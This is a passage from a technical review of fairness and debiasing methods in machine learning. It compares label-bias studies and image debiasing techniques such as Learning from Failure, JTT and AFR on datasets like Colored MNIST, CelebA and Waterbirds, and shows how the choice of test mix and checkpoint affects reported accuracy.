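Legast and colleagues conclude that fairness and accuracy don't conflict when the test data are free of unwanted bias. But the clean data they chose to distort had nearly equal pass rates across groups, so a model that predicts the clean labels well must also come close to demographic parity. To that extent, they assumed there was no conflict.

Wick and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that random guessing also satisfies demographic parity, so their assumption makes gains in both fairness and accuracy possible but doesn't guarantee them. The evidence supports this reply. Massaging moved the selected student data towards parity but made the predictions worse. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) reports a similar failure with injected label bias. It compared two fairness methods with methods designed for noisy labels. The fairness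 methods had smaller gaps between groups but lower F1 scores, because they often changed predictions in the wrong direction.

Legast and colleagues add that their clean data need not be perfectly fair, because they are comparing those data with distorted copies. This justifies the comparison between methods, but a developer can't use it to tell whether a real dataset is a distorted copy of a fair world.

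Favier and Calders, in *How to be Fair? A Discussion and Future Perspectives* (2024), object to the usual test of accuracy. They argue that people who impose fairness because they believe their data are biased shouldn't trust the same data to measure accuracy. This is convincing when biased data are the reason for the constraint. But a lender with sound repayment records might adopt equalised odds for other reasons, such as the incentive it creates to improve predictions. The recorded labels would then be the right ones for measuring accuracy.

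Data can sometimes rule out the assumption of a fair world. In a small example by Favier and colleagues, 71% of men have a positive label, including all those with a doctorate and none of those with only a bachelor's degree. Random label bias would have left exceptions to this pattern, so the men's true rate must also be 71%. Among women, 27% have a positive label, including two-thirds of those with a doctorate. At least two-thirds of truly positive women must therefore have kept their label, so the women's true rate is at most 41%. Random label bias could not have produced these records if men and women had equal base rates.

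The check requires accurate probabilities for every type of person, and it cannot detect selection bias in a world with equal base rates. It also assumes that, among people with the same group and true label, bias is equally likely to affect everyone, whatever their other features. Favier and Calders call this assumption unrealistic. The grade penalty violates the assumption because the penalty affects borderline students most.

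NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), published anonymous reviews that raised other criticisms. One reviewer suspected the paper of attacking a straw man, because researchers who assume biased labels generally know that a loss of accuracy measured on those labels isn't a loss of true accuracy. The reviewer also noted that Fish and colleagues had already tested fairness methods on simulated label bias, and that the new paper included only one method from earlier work. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer admitted that they might have underestimated the confusion in the field and revised the paper's score. Another reviewer objected to the reliance on synthetic data and asked how developers would find unlabelled data that were already fair. A third thought the paper's new view of the trade-off could be highly influential.

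### Records with two sets of labels

When a dataset has both clean and biased labels, researchers don't have to simulate the bias. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, built such a dataset from the school records of 428 boys and 428 girls. They used exam results as the clean labels because every student had sat the exam and boys and girls passed at similar rates, 81% and 84%.

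Lenders and Calders then collected people's prejudiced judgements of students, using a procedure described in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024). Each participant read eight student profiles, with details such as study time and alcohol consumption, ranked the students and predicted their grades. Some participants first saw information suggesting that boys do worse at school. For the main tests, they changed the labels of each participant's two lowest-ranked students to "fail" and the two highest-ranked to "pass". After this change, 85% of the girls who had really passed were still labelled "pass", compared with 70% of the boys. The errors also followed stereotypes about behaviour, and many affected students who studied for less than two hours a week or drank heavily.

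Lenders and Calders trained models on the biased labels and scored them against both sets. Massaging and the reductions method, which imposes parity during training, looked effective when scored against the biased labels. When scored against the exam results, they reduced the gap between boys and girls but were less accurate than models with no fairness step. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because the methods equalised pass rates without finding the students who deserved to pass. Situation testing did better, especially with logistic regression. It looks for similar people who received different decisions and corrects their labels.

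Pass rates in the clean labels differed by only 3.5 points between groups, yet two methods that moved predictions towards parity still lost accuracy. This is evidence that a nearly fair world does not guarantee gains in both fairness and accuracy.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested ten fairness methods at different strengths on the same student records and obtained more favourable results. Accuracy fell as fairness rose when predictions were scored against the biased labels, but it rose with fairness when they were scored against the exam results. Methods with a better trade-off on the biased labels did worse when scored against the exam results.

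Both studies found that biased labels can mislead a developer choosing a method, but they disagree about how often parity improves true accuracy. They used different models and settings, and Defrance and colleagues also counted parents' education as a protected attribute. The dataset is also small: even if all 856 students serve as test cases, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so chance could explain small differences between methods.

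Defrance and colleagues say datasets with two sets of labels are rare, and they suspect some bias remains in the exam results. Lenders points out that some families may have been able to pay for private lessons, so the exam results may record performance fairly without showing what each student could have achieved with equal support.

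## Coloured digits and faces: how debiasing raises bias-conflicting accuracy

Unlike the student records in the label-bias experiments, the image datasets that debiasing researchers use most have correct labels, but nearly all the training images of a class share some irrelevant feature. Colored MNIST, for example, consists of handwritten digits dyed so that most 0s have one colour, most 1s another, and so on. A network trained to recognise these digits often learns to rely on their colour, which is called shortcut learning, and fails when a digit appears in an unusual one.

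### Why standard training learns the colour

Suppose 99% of 10,000 training digits have their usual colour. A rule that uses only colour gets 9,900 of them right and the other 100 wrong, so learning the digits' shapes can lower the training error by at most one percentage point. A large network can also remove that error by memorising the 100 images, which doesn't help it classify new digits in unusual colours.

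But a strong correlation does harm only if the bias attribute is easier to learn than the label. Nam and colleagues showed this by swapping which attribute was the label, digit or colour, on data that were 99% bias-aligned. A network trained to recognise the digit had an accuracy of 50.3% on a balanced test set, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on digits with random colours. With colour as the label, the correlation was just as strong, but accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% for a network trained without the correlation.

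The easy feature is also learned first. In the same experiments, the loss on aligned examples quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on conflicting examples rose at first and started to fall only after that. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for this in an idealised network with two labels:

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

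Here α is the aligned share of the training data, and βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the shortcut and the real feature. If 95% of examples are aligned, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the real feature to dominate early training. At 75% it must be more than twice as strong, and at 50% it never dominates. Nobody knows these strengths for real images, so the formula is more useful for explaining which feature a model learns first than for predicting it.

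The condition also suggests collecting more conflicting examples. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) tested this on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs, with blond hair as the label and sex as the bias attribute. As the share of conflicting training images grew, accuracy rose on both a balanced test set and a purely conflicting one. But developers often can't find more of these images, or don't know which attribute is causing the problem.

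### Learning from Failure

In 2020, most debiasing methods needed either a label for each image's bias attribute or some knowledge of what kind of bias to expect. That year, Nam and colleagues proposed Learning from Failure (LfF), which needs neither. It trains two networks at the same time, one that learns the bias and another that gives more weight to the examples the first gets wrong.

Let p be the probability a network gives to the correct label. Standard training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p. The biased network instead minimises the generalised cross-entropy

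GCE = (1 − p^q) / q, with q = 0.7

The gradient of this loss, which determines how strongly an example changes the network, is p^q times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. An example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence under cross-entropy, and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The example with p = 0.1 therefore has about twice as much influence on the network's output as the one with p = 0.9, rather than nine times as much under cross-entropy. An example with p = 0.01 has less than half as much influence under GCE as the one with p = 0.9. As a result, the biased network learns mostly from examples that fit its early predictions, and these are mostly aligned.

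The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but multiplies each example's loss by a weight:

W = CE(biased) / (CE(biased) + CE(debiased))

Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 95% on an aligned image and 5% on a conflicting one, while the debiased network gives 70% and 40%. The biased and debiased networks' losses are 0.05 and 0.36 on the aligned image, and 3.00 and 0.92 on the conflicting one. The aligned image gets a weight of 0.05/0.41 = 0.13, and the conflicting image gets 3.00/3.91 = 0.77.

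A sixfold difference in weight is not enough when 99 images in 100 are aligned, because the conflicting image would have only 6% of the total. If the biased network were more extreme, with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, the weights would be 0.003 and 0.88, and the conflicting image would have 76% of the total. This is why Nam and colleagues amplify the bias. When they trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy on balanced digits fell from the full method's 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than standard training.

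### Results on digits and faces

Each cell in the table below gives the result for standard training, then for LfF. The digit rows differ in how much of the training data was aligned. In the CelebA rows, gender is the bias attribute. The aligned cases include men without heavy make-up and blond women, while the conflicting cases include women without heavy make-up and blond men. Nam and colleagues reported accuracy on the balanced and conflicting test sets. The aligned figures follow from those two, because conflicting examples make up 90% of the balanced digits and half of the balanced faces.

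| Task | Balanced test set | Conflicting examples | Aligned examples (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 95% aligned | 77.6% → 85.4% | 75.2% → 85.8% | 99.8% → 82% |
| Digits, 98% aligned | 62.3% → 80.5% | 58.1% → 80.7% | 99.7% → 79% |
| Digits, 99% aligned | 50.3% → 74.0% | 44.8% → 74.2% | 99.9% → 72% |
| Digits, 99.5% aligned | 35.3% → 63.4% | 28.2% → 63.5% | 100% → 62% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 70.3% → 84.2% | 52.5% → 81.2% | 88.0% → 87.2% |
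| CelebA, heavy make-up | 62.0% → 66.2% | 33.8% → 45.5% | 90.3% → 86.9% |

The calculated figures for the digits are rough, because an error of one point in a published average would change them by about ten. Nam and colleagues describe their debiased network as about 80% accurate on both kinds of digit. By either estimate, the network lost around 20 points or more on aligned digits in most of these settings.

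So the gain on digits depends heavily on the test set. When 99% of the training data were aligned, LfF was 24 points more accurate than standard training on the balanced set. If half the test digits were conflicting, LfF would be 73% accurate and standard training 72%, based on the table's figures. On a test set with the same mix as the training data, standard training would be more than 99% accurate and LfF about 72%.

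For blond hair, LfF gained 29 points on conflicting faces and lost less than one on aligned faces. It would therefore be more accurate than the undebiased network on any test set with more than about 2.5% conflicting faces, provided the two groups within each kind were equally common. For heavy make-up, the threshold is about 22%. Make-up was also the harder task, and even after debiasing, the network classified fewer than half of the conflicting faces correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

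### When the equalised-odds gap narrows

As in the X-ray example, each half of equalised odds compares an aligned cell with a conflicting one. For blond hair,

TPR(women) − TPR(men) = accuracy on blond women − accuracy on blond men

FPR(women) − FPR(men) = accuracy on non-blond men − accuracy on non-blond women

The average of the two differences equals average aligned accuracy minus average conflicting accuracy. On CelebA, LfF reduced this gap from 35.5 to 6.0 points for blond hair and from 56.5 to 41.4 points for heavy make-up.

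The equalised-odds gap is usually defined as the larger of the two differences, ignoring their signs, so it can't be smaller than that average. It can be much larger, because a positive difference and a negative one cancel out in the average. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of women but only 60% of men, whatever their hair colour, perhaps because the men's photographs are darker. Aligned and conflicting accuracy are both 75%, but the equalised-odds gap is 30 points. Debiasing against the link between gender and hair colour wouldn't remove this kind of gap.

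Direct measurements on CelebA show that LfF often narrows the gap, but by very different amounts. *AIM-Fair* (2025) reports three tasks:

| Label and protected attribute | Equalised-odds gap, standard → LfF | Overall accuracy, standard → LfF |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, gender | 25.3 → 17.0 | 88.2% → 87.1% |
| Smiling, age | 15.6 → 14.3 | 88.3% → 85.3% |
| Young, gender | 52.0 → 43.6 | 77.7% → 77.4% |

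The gap also depends on how strong the correlation is in the training data. *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (2025) varied how strongly wearing a necktie correlated with smiling in CelebA, and the gap grew with the correlation for every method tested.

If debiasing raises accuracy on bias-conflicting examples by g points and lowers accuracy on bias-aligned examples by l points, the gap between the two shrinks by g + l points. A narrower gap may therefore come from higher bias-conflicting accuracy, lower bias-aligned accuracy, or both. On the coloured digits, about half of the reduction in the gap under LfF came from lower bias-aligned accuracy.

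*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) contains a clearer case of levelling down. The researchers trained several methods on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs labelled young or old. All the young people in their training data were women and all the old people were men. Standard training left a 53-point gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy, which SelecMix, a method that blends pairs of training images, reduced to about 5 points. But SelecMix gained only 13 points on conflicting faces and lost 34 on aligned ones, so average accuracy fell from 70.5% to 60.1%.

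### Models that overcorrect

If g + l is larger than the original difference, the model becomes less accurate on aligned examples than on conflicting ones. Seo and colleagues found this on photographs of dogs and cats, with fur colour as the bias attribute. Standard training correctly classified about 93.5% of aligned animals and 25.8% of conflicting ones, while SelecMix correctly classified about 29.0% and 81.0%. SelecMix had the highest conflicting accuracy of the nine methods they compared, but on an even mix of the two kinds its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 59.7% for standard training. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds shrank from 68 points to 52 and reversed direction.

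These figures come from the point in training where each method did best on conflicting test images. Seo and colleagues criticise this way of choosing models. When they chose by accuracy on held-out training data instead, SelecMix reached 72.3% on aligned animal images and 32.4% on conflicting ones. Choosing only by accuracy on conflicting images had favoured an overcorrected model.

The weights in LfF show how reweighting can overcorrect when there are only two labels. In the example with the more extreme biased network, the conflicting image had 76% of the total weight. The debiased network is then in effect trained on data in which three-quarters of the images conflict with the original correlation, so predicting the opposite of what gender suggests would be a useful shortcut. The formula doesn't correct for this, because if the debiased network starts to get an aligned image wrong, its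 loss rises and the image's weight becomes even smaller. The danger is smaller with ten digits and ten colours, since conflicting digits are spread over nine colours and should make up 90% of balanced data.

Debiasing should not make a model's predictions independent of the bias attribute on biased training data. This condition, called demographic parity, rules out even a perfect hair-colour classifier when most blond people in the data are women. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Coditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) proves, for a simple linear model of how images and labels arise, that the best classifier satisfies equalised odds but not full independence. Many earlier methods enforced full independence. The paper cites an age classifier whose accuracy on a balanced test set fell from 78.9% to 78.1% when its developers did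 this for gender.

### Keeping the biased network biased

LfF depends on the biased network continuing to get conflicting examples wrong. If that network memorises the conflicting image in the earlier example and gives its correct label a probability of 95%, the image's weight drops from 0.77 to 0.05.

*Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) found this in practice when training biased networks on CelebA and composite car images. The networks' training errors on conflicting images fell steadily with both ordinary cross-entropy and GCE. Stopping early isn't a good solution because the network hasn't fully learned the bias by then. If it still gets 2% of 9,900 aligned images wrong, those 198 mistakes outnumber all 100 conflicting images.

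After each pass through the training data, their method, also called Echoes, halves the weight of every image the biased network misclassifies, except in classes where the error rate is still high. An image whose weight has been halved three times has a weight of 1/8, so the biased network is less likely to memorise it. The debiased network uses the inverse weights (8 for this image), adjusted so that each class has the same total.

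Hu and colleagues tested Echoes on recognising smiles in CelebA, using training data skewed by both gender and age and a test set with equal numbers in every group. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 36.0% to 58.7%, and the average accuracy gap between gender-aligned and gender-conflicting images fell from 41.0 to 7.3 points. With LfF, that gap was 42.1 points. But average accuracy was 69.5% with Echoes, down from 76.0% with standard training. Debiasing can therefore lower overall accuracy even on a balanced test set, if accuracy falls more on aligned cases than it rises on conflicting ones.

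In *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) train two biased networks to identify conflicting images. Both networks learn from an image if both give its correct label a high probability, and neither does if both give it a low one. If only one gives it a high probability, that network has probably memorised a conflicting image, so the method reverses its training step to undo this. The lower the average probability the two networks give an image's correct label throughout training, the more likely the image is to be conflicting. On a measure of how well such scores rank conflicting images above aligned ones, this method reached 98.8% on digits and 67.6% on CelebA, compared with 37.0% and 27.8% for scores from a network trained with LfF's loss.

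### Balancing gradients

Even when images are correctly labelled as bias-aligned or bias-conflicting, fixed weights can stop working during training. An image's influence on the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the image's correct class, so this influence nearly vanishes once the network has memorised the image.

Suppose a batch has 98 aligned images and 2 conflicting ones, and each aligned image has a weight of 2/98. If p starts at 0.5 for every image, the two groups have equal total influence. Later, p might be 0.98 for the aligned images and 0.995 for the two conflicting ones, which are few enough to memorise. The aligned images then have four times as much total influence, and the network starts relying on the shortcut again. Zhao and colleagues observed this on Colored MNIST, where accuracy with fixed weights rose quickly and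 then declined.

Their remedy, gradient alignment, recalculates the weight of aligned images for every batch:

r = Σ(1 − p) over conflicting images / (γ × Σ(1 − p) over aligned images)

The constant γ adjusts the balance between the two kinds, which have equal influence throughout when γ = 1. In the example, r starts at 2/98 and falls to about a quarter of that.

On digits with 98% aligned training data, the full method reached 89.5% on a balanced test set at its best point in training and 88.9% at the end, while LfF fell from 86.7% to 75.1%. On CelebA hair colour, LfF lost 23 points between its best point and the end of training, while the new method fell from 89.5% to 87.4%. Both methods also improved on standard training's equalised-odds score of 0.43 (higher is better), with LfF at 0.76 and the new method at 0.91. LfF did better on demographic parity, scoring 0.80 to the new method's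 0.73.

Dwivedi, Kumari and Kurmi (2024), in *CosFairNet*, argue that any method that reduces the weight of aligned images discards useful information, since those images still show what digits and faces look like. They keep the first layers of the two networks similar, so that the debiased network can use the same edges and textures, and make the final layers dissimilar. They report an average improvement of about 3% over LfF on Colored MNIST.

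### Results from 2025 and 2026

LfF is now used mainly as a baseline. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Finding Unbiased Subnetworks in Vanilla Models* (unrelated to the hiring paper with a similar title), start from an ordinary trained network and switch off some of its neurons without changing the rest. They use the original biased data, with extra weight on the rare combinations, to learn which neurons to remove. For CelebA hair colour, this raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 76.5% to 89.7%, and further training of the remaining neurons raised it to 91.8%. These results required gender labels; with labels guessed from a biased network's predictions, accuracy was 87.5%.

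They also tested digits on coloured backgrounds, where LfF's results depended on how extreme the bias was:

| Method | 99% aligned | 99.7% aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.9% | 66.1% |
| LfF | 95.1% | 63.7% |
| Neurons removed | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| Neurons removed, then further training | 98.1% | 95.9% |

*Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) found the same pattern, with LfF's performance improving as the bias grew stronger and then declining when it became extreme.

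If every training image is aligned, LfF has no conflicting images to give more weight to. Seo and colleagues found that LfF classified only 1.1% of conflicting digits correctly in this case. Their method, BiasEdit, creates the missing examples. A vision-language model lists keywords for each image, and a statistical test picks the keyword that reveals most about each class, other than the class name. An image editor then changes either that attribute or the class, for example by turning a young woman into a young man or an old woman.

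BiasEdit correctly classified 91.3% of bias-conflicting digits and 96.6% of bias-aligned ones. On the BFFHQ faces, bias-conflicting accuracy rose from 38.0% to 62.5%, while bias-aligned accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The comparison with older methods isn't entirely like for like, because the pretrained models add information about faces and colours from other data. The gain did not come from having more images. When Seo and colleagues cut the edited training set back to its original size, average accuracy on faces was 80.3%, compared with 80.7% with all the images.

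*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) corrects a trained network without bias labels or retraining, and raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.4% to 53.8%. The paper cites much higher results, 81.1% to 88.9%, for methods that use some bias labels and retrain at least part of the network.

Heavy make-up is still a standard test alongside blond hair, for instance in *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025), but debiasing may only partly solve it. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reduced its measure of bias to 0.05 on coloured digits but only to 0.35 on CelebA, where gender remained partly entangled with signs of make-up.

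### How much aligned accuracy matters

Many debiasing studies have treated accuracy on conflicting examples as the main result, and some reported nothing else for certain datasets. Nam and colleagues built a test with only conflicting examples, using photographs of six actions. The training images show each action in a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test images show it in other places. LfF raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%, but the test doesn't measure accuracy on typical images, such as climbers on rock walls, which may have fallen.

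The argument for this practice is that aligned accuracy is weak evidence of what a network has learned. The deliberately biased network in LfF classified nearly all aligned digits correctly but did little better than guessing on conflicting ones. Accuracy on the conflicting digits is therefore a better test of whether a network can recognise a digit's shape.

For users of the model, though, both kinds of error matter, to degrees that depend on the setting. Reimers and colleagues give the example of a camera that warns drivers of aquaplaning. Photographing aquaplaning on public roads is too dangerous, so all the training images of it come from a test facility, while the images of safe driving come from ordinary roads. In use, the background is always an ordinary road, so every dangerous case is conflicting and every safe one is aligned. An overcorrected model that treated every ordinary road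 as dangerous would have perfect conflicting accuracy, but it would sound the alarm constantly.

In other settings, the correlation persists after deployment. Reimers and colleagues mention a system that predicts absence from work, where sex may be related to actual absence because of pregnancy. An employer might still want predictions that ignore this effect for reasons of fairness, but those predictions could be less accurate for the actual workforce.

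Developers may not know which situation they are in, or whether their data are biased at all. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* therefore recommends also testing debiasing methods on unbiased training data, to check that they don't seriously damage a model that had learned no shortcut.

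## Birds and cars: how the mix of test images decides which method wins

On the coloured digits, 90% of the test images conflicted with the training correlation, which gave debiasing a large advantage. On Waterbirds, another standard benchmark, half of the test images conflict with the correlation in its own training data. But researchers usually weight the results so that these images count for only about 5% of average accuracy, which favours standard training.

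*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the bias attribute is whether the background shows water or land.

| Group | Training images | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
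| Landbird on land (aligned) | 3,498 | 73% | 39% |
| Waterbird on water (aligned) | 1,057 | 22% | 11% |
| Landbird on water (conflicting) | 184 | 4% | 39% |
| Waterbird on land (conflicting) | 56 | 1% | 11% |

### Two ways to use a standard model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT) and Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) both start with a standard model and then give more weight to the images it handles badly. Neither requires background labels for the training images.

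Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT), train a standard model for a limited number of passes through the data, so that it learns the shortcut but doesn't memorise the exceptions. They then train a new model on a dataset in which each training image the first model got wrong appears λ times and every other image appears once. JTT therefore sets the image weights once, whereas LfF adjusts them throughout training.

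The list is usually far from perfect. Suppose the initial model gets 150 of the 240 conflicting images wrong, along with 320 of the 4,555 aligned ones. If λ is 20, the new training set has 3,090 conflicting images and 10,635 aligned ones, so the conflicting share rises from 5% to about 23%. These error counts are invented, but they give the list an F1 score of 0.42, the same score that *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) reports for JTT on Waterbirds.

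AFR doesn't train a second network. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes how it keeps the standard model's features and retrains only the last layer, which turns those features into a prediction. It does this on a separate set of images, giving each one a weight proportional to

β × exp(−γp)

Here p is the probability the standard model gives to the correct label, and β is one divided by the number of images in that class. If γ is 4, an image with p = 0.2 has about 20 times the weight of an image in the same class with p = 0.95. If γ is 0, the method only balances the classes. The method can work because a standard network often learns to recognise the bird as well as the background, even if its last layer relies too much on the background.

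Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, list these results for Waterbirds:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| JTT | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| AFR | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO, the method Sagawa and colleagues tested, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. It requires a group label for every training image, so researchers often treat its performance as an upper limit for methods that don't use those labels.

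Standard training has the highest average accuracy here and the lowest worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off across two image datasets and two text datasets, where JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

### What the average measures

The averages in the table follow Sagawa and colleagues' definition of average accuracy, which is accuracy on data with the same distribution as the training set. This differs from the share of test images that each model classified correctly. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) explains that, because the Waterbirds test set is balanced, the average is calculated by weighting each test image by its group's share of the training data.

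This gives waterbirds on land a weight of only 1%. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a standard model trained with early stopping had an average accuracy of 93.8% but got only 6.7% of its worst group right. Group DRO with early stopping had a slightly lower average, 93.2%, and got 86.0% of its worst group right.

On the test images as they stand, without weighting, the order of the methods could be different. Li and colleagues don't give the accuracy for each group, so the unweighted averages can't be calculated exactly, but their figures set limits. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for all three methods, the unweighted accuracy is

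- between 86% and 96% for standard training
- between 90% and 95% for JTT
- between 92% and 96% for AFR

Standard training falls near the bottom of its range if it also often misclassifies landbirds over water, and near the top if it rarely does.

Pastore and colleagues report enough to calculate both averages for their method, MoDAD. It trains a deliberately biased network, uses an anomaly detector to find the images in each class that are outliers for that network, and gives those images more weight. They report accuracy on the balanced test set and on its conflicting half, and the other two columns are calculated from these figures.

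| Method | Conflicting images | Aligned images (calculated) | Balanced test set | Training mix (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.3% | 98.1% | 91.2% | 97.4% |
| MoDAD | 89.4% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 97.2% |

MoDAD is 2.3 points more accurate on the balanced set but 0.2 points less accurate on the training mix. The 0.2-point difference is well within the variation between runs, so the two methods are practically equal on the training mix. Their accuracies would be exactly equal on a test set with about 9% conflicting images.

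The two kinds of average are easy to confuse. Pastore and colleagues list LfF with an average of 97.5% and a conflicting accuracy of 75.2%, and conclude that it has the highest average of the methods that don't use bias labels. But a model that gets 75.2% of conflicting images right can score at most 87.6% on a test set that is half conflicting. The 97.5% must therefore be a weighted average, which is comparable to MoDAD's 97.2%, not its 93.5%.

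### Choosing settings without group labels

Standard training's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 72.6% in Li and colleagues' table, 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' main experiment and 44.9% in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' tests. Its average accuracy is above 97% in all three. Part of the difference in worst-group accuracy comes from network size, and part from how the researchers chose the network's settings.

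Debiasing methods have the same problem and usually have more settings to choose. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on a small validation set with group labels and describe those labels as essential, although Li and colleagues mark the method as needing no group labels for validation.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the methods without them, trying many settings for each and keeping the one with the highest average accuracy on validation data weighted like the training set. With settings chosen this way, JTT got 44.5% of the worst group right, no better than standard training. Other settings in the same search would have reached about 60%. LfF got 51.1% right, compared with about 68% at its best setting.

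They found a reason for this in how accuracy changes during training. After a network has learned the background, its accuracy on conflicting validation images rises for a while as its accuracy on aligned ones temporarily falls. Aligned images dominate the average, so the average falls too. A developer who stops training when the average starts to fall will therefore keep a network that still relies on the background.

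The paper's own method, TAB, has no extra settings to tune. It records each training image's loss throughout training, divides every class into two clusters with similar loss histories, and repeats images from the smaller cluster until the two are the same size. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 55.9% and its average accuracy was 97.5%, compared with an average of 97.7% for standard training.

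### Choosing a checkpoint on conflicting test images

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. On the dog and cat photographs, choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on conflicting test images favoured an overcorrected model. Seo and colleagues found the same on Waterbirds, in a test where every training image was aligned. Each cell below gives accuracy on conflicting images, accuracy on aligned images, and the mean of the two, in that order.

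| Method | Chosen on held-out training data | Chosen on conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.7 / 95.1 / 58.4 | 34.2 / 93.7 / 63.9 |
| LfF | 39.9 / 83.5 / 61.7 | 71.6 / 63.6 / 67.6 |
| SelecMix | 54.7 / 84.2 / 69.4 | 83.7 / 27.9 / 55.8 |
| BiasEdit | 58.3 / 91.5 / 74.9 | 69.0 / 83.1 / 76.1 |

When the checkpoint was chosen by its accuracy on conflicting test images, SelecMix had the highest accuracy on those images of all nine methods, and BiasEdit came fifth. But the SelecMix checkpoint got only 27.9% of aligned images right, so its mean accuracy was eight points below standard training's. BiasEdit had the highest mean accuracy under both rules for choosing the checkpoint.

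The rule for choosing a checkpoint changed SelecMix's result far more than BiasEdit's. Choosing on conflicting images instead of held-out training data raised SelecMix's accuracy on conflicting images by 29 points and lowered its accuracy on aligned images by 56. If 5% of test images were conflicting, as in the usual Waterbirds training data, the SelecMix checkpoint chosen on conflicting images would be about 31% accurate, and the one chosen on held-out training data about 83%.

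Choosing on test images also means that the test no longer measures performance on unseen data. But if held-out training data contain no conflicting images, a developer can't use them to tell whether a model relies on the background. Seo and colleagues suggest testing for this with edited images, such as a waterbird moved onto land.

### The Align-Conflict score

Lee and colleagues proposed choosing settings and checkpoints by the Align-Conflict (AC) score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on aligned validation images (a) and on conflicting ones (c):

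AC = 2ac / (a + c)

The score can't be more than twice the lower of the two accuracies, so a model can't make up for failing on one kind of image by doing very well on the other. With the test figures above, the SelecMix checkpoint chosen on held-out training data would score 66 and the one chosen on conflicting images would score 42.

Lee and colleagues chose models either by AC score or by average validation accuracy, and averaged the results over nine methods, including standard training. On Waterbirds with 5% conflicting training images, choosing by AC score instead of average accuracy raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 66.3% to 72.6%, and on its conflicting half from 42.8% to 61.1%. The ratio of the true positive rates for the two backgrounds, which is 1 under equal opportunity, rose from 0.48 to 0.67. The choice made much less difference on the BFFHQ face photographs. With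 0.5% conflicting training images, balanced accuracy was 74.4% when models were chosen by average accuracy and 74.3% when they were chosen by AC score.

The score requires someone to label the validation images as aligned or conflicting, though not the rest of the training data. It can also be very noisy. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training images would include only about 24 conflicting images, so an accuracy of 50% on them would have a standard error of 10 percentage points.

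The AC score also weights both kinds of image equally, whatever their shares in the population where the model will be used. A developer who knows those shares and cares only about overall accuracy should weight the two accuracies by them instead.

### When there is little or no bias to remove

Lee and colleagues also tested methods on training data with 20% conflicting images and chose every model by its AC score. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets, first for standard training and then for LfF.

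| Dataset | 0.5% conflicting in training | 20% conflicting in training |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 34.6% → 62.0% | 92.8% → 90.8% |
| BFFHQ | 73.5% → 73.1% | 95.5% → 83.6% |
| Waterbirds | 64.2% → 59.8% | 79.2% → 72.9% |

On the digits, LfF helped greatly when the correlation was strong and hurt slightly when it was weaker. On BFFHQ and Waterbirds, it was less accurate than standard training at every correlation strength tested, even though a balanced test set should favour debiasing. Part of the reason may be that these networks were trained from scratch on fairly small datasets. Pastore and colleagues' standard model, pretrained on a large general image collection, was already 91.2% accurate on balanced Waterbirds images.

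The weaker correlation still affected the standard models. With 20% conflicting images in training, they were 5 to 20 points less accurate on conflicting test images than on aligned ones in these three datasets. But on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, LfF did worse than standard training even on the conflicting images it is meant to help with.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied the correlation more widely, from 50% to 99.5%. They coloured handwritten digits and trained networks to tell odd digits from even, using two colours, or to name the digit, using ten. TAB's average accuracy stayed close to that of standard training throughout. They describe 50% as unbiased, which is true only with two colours. With ten colours and no correlation, a digit would have its usual colour 10% of the time, so 50% is still a strong link.

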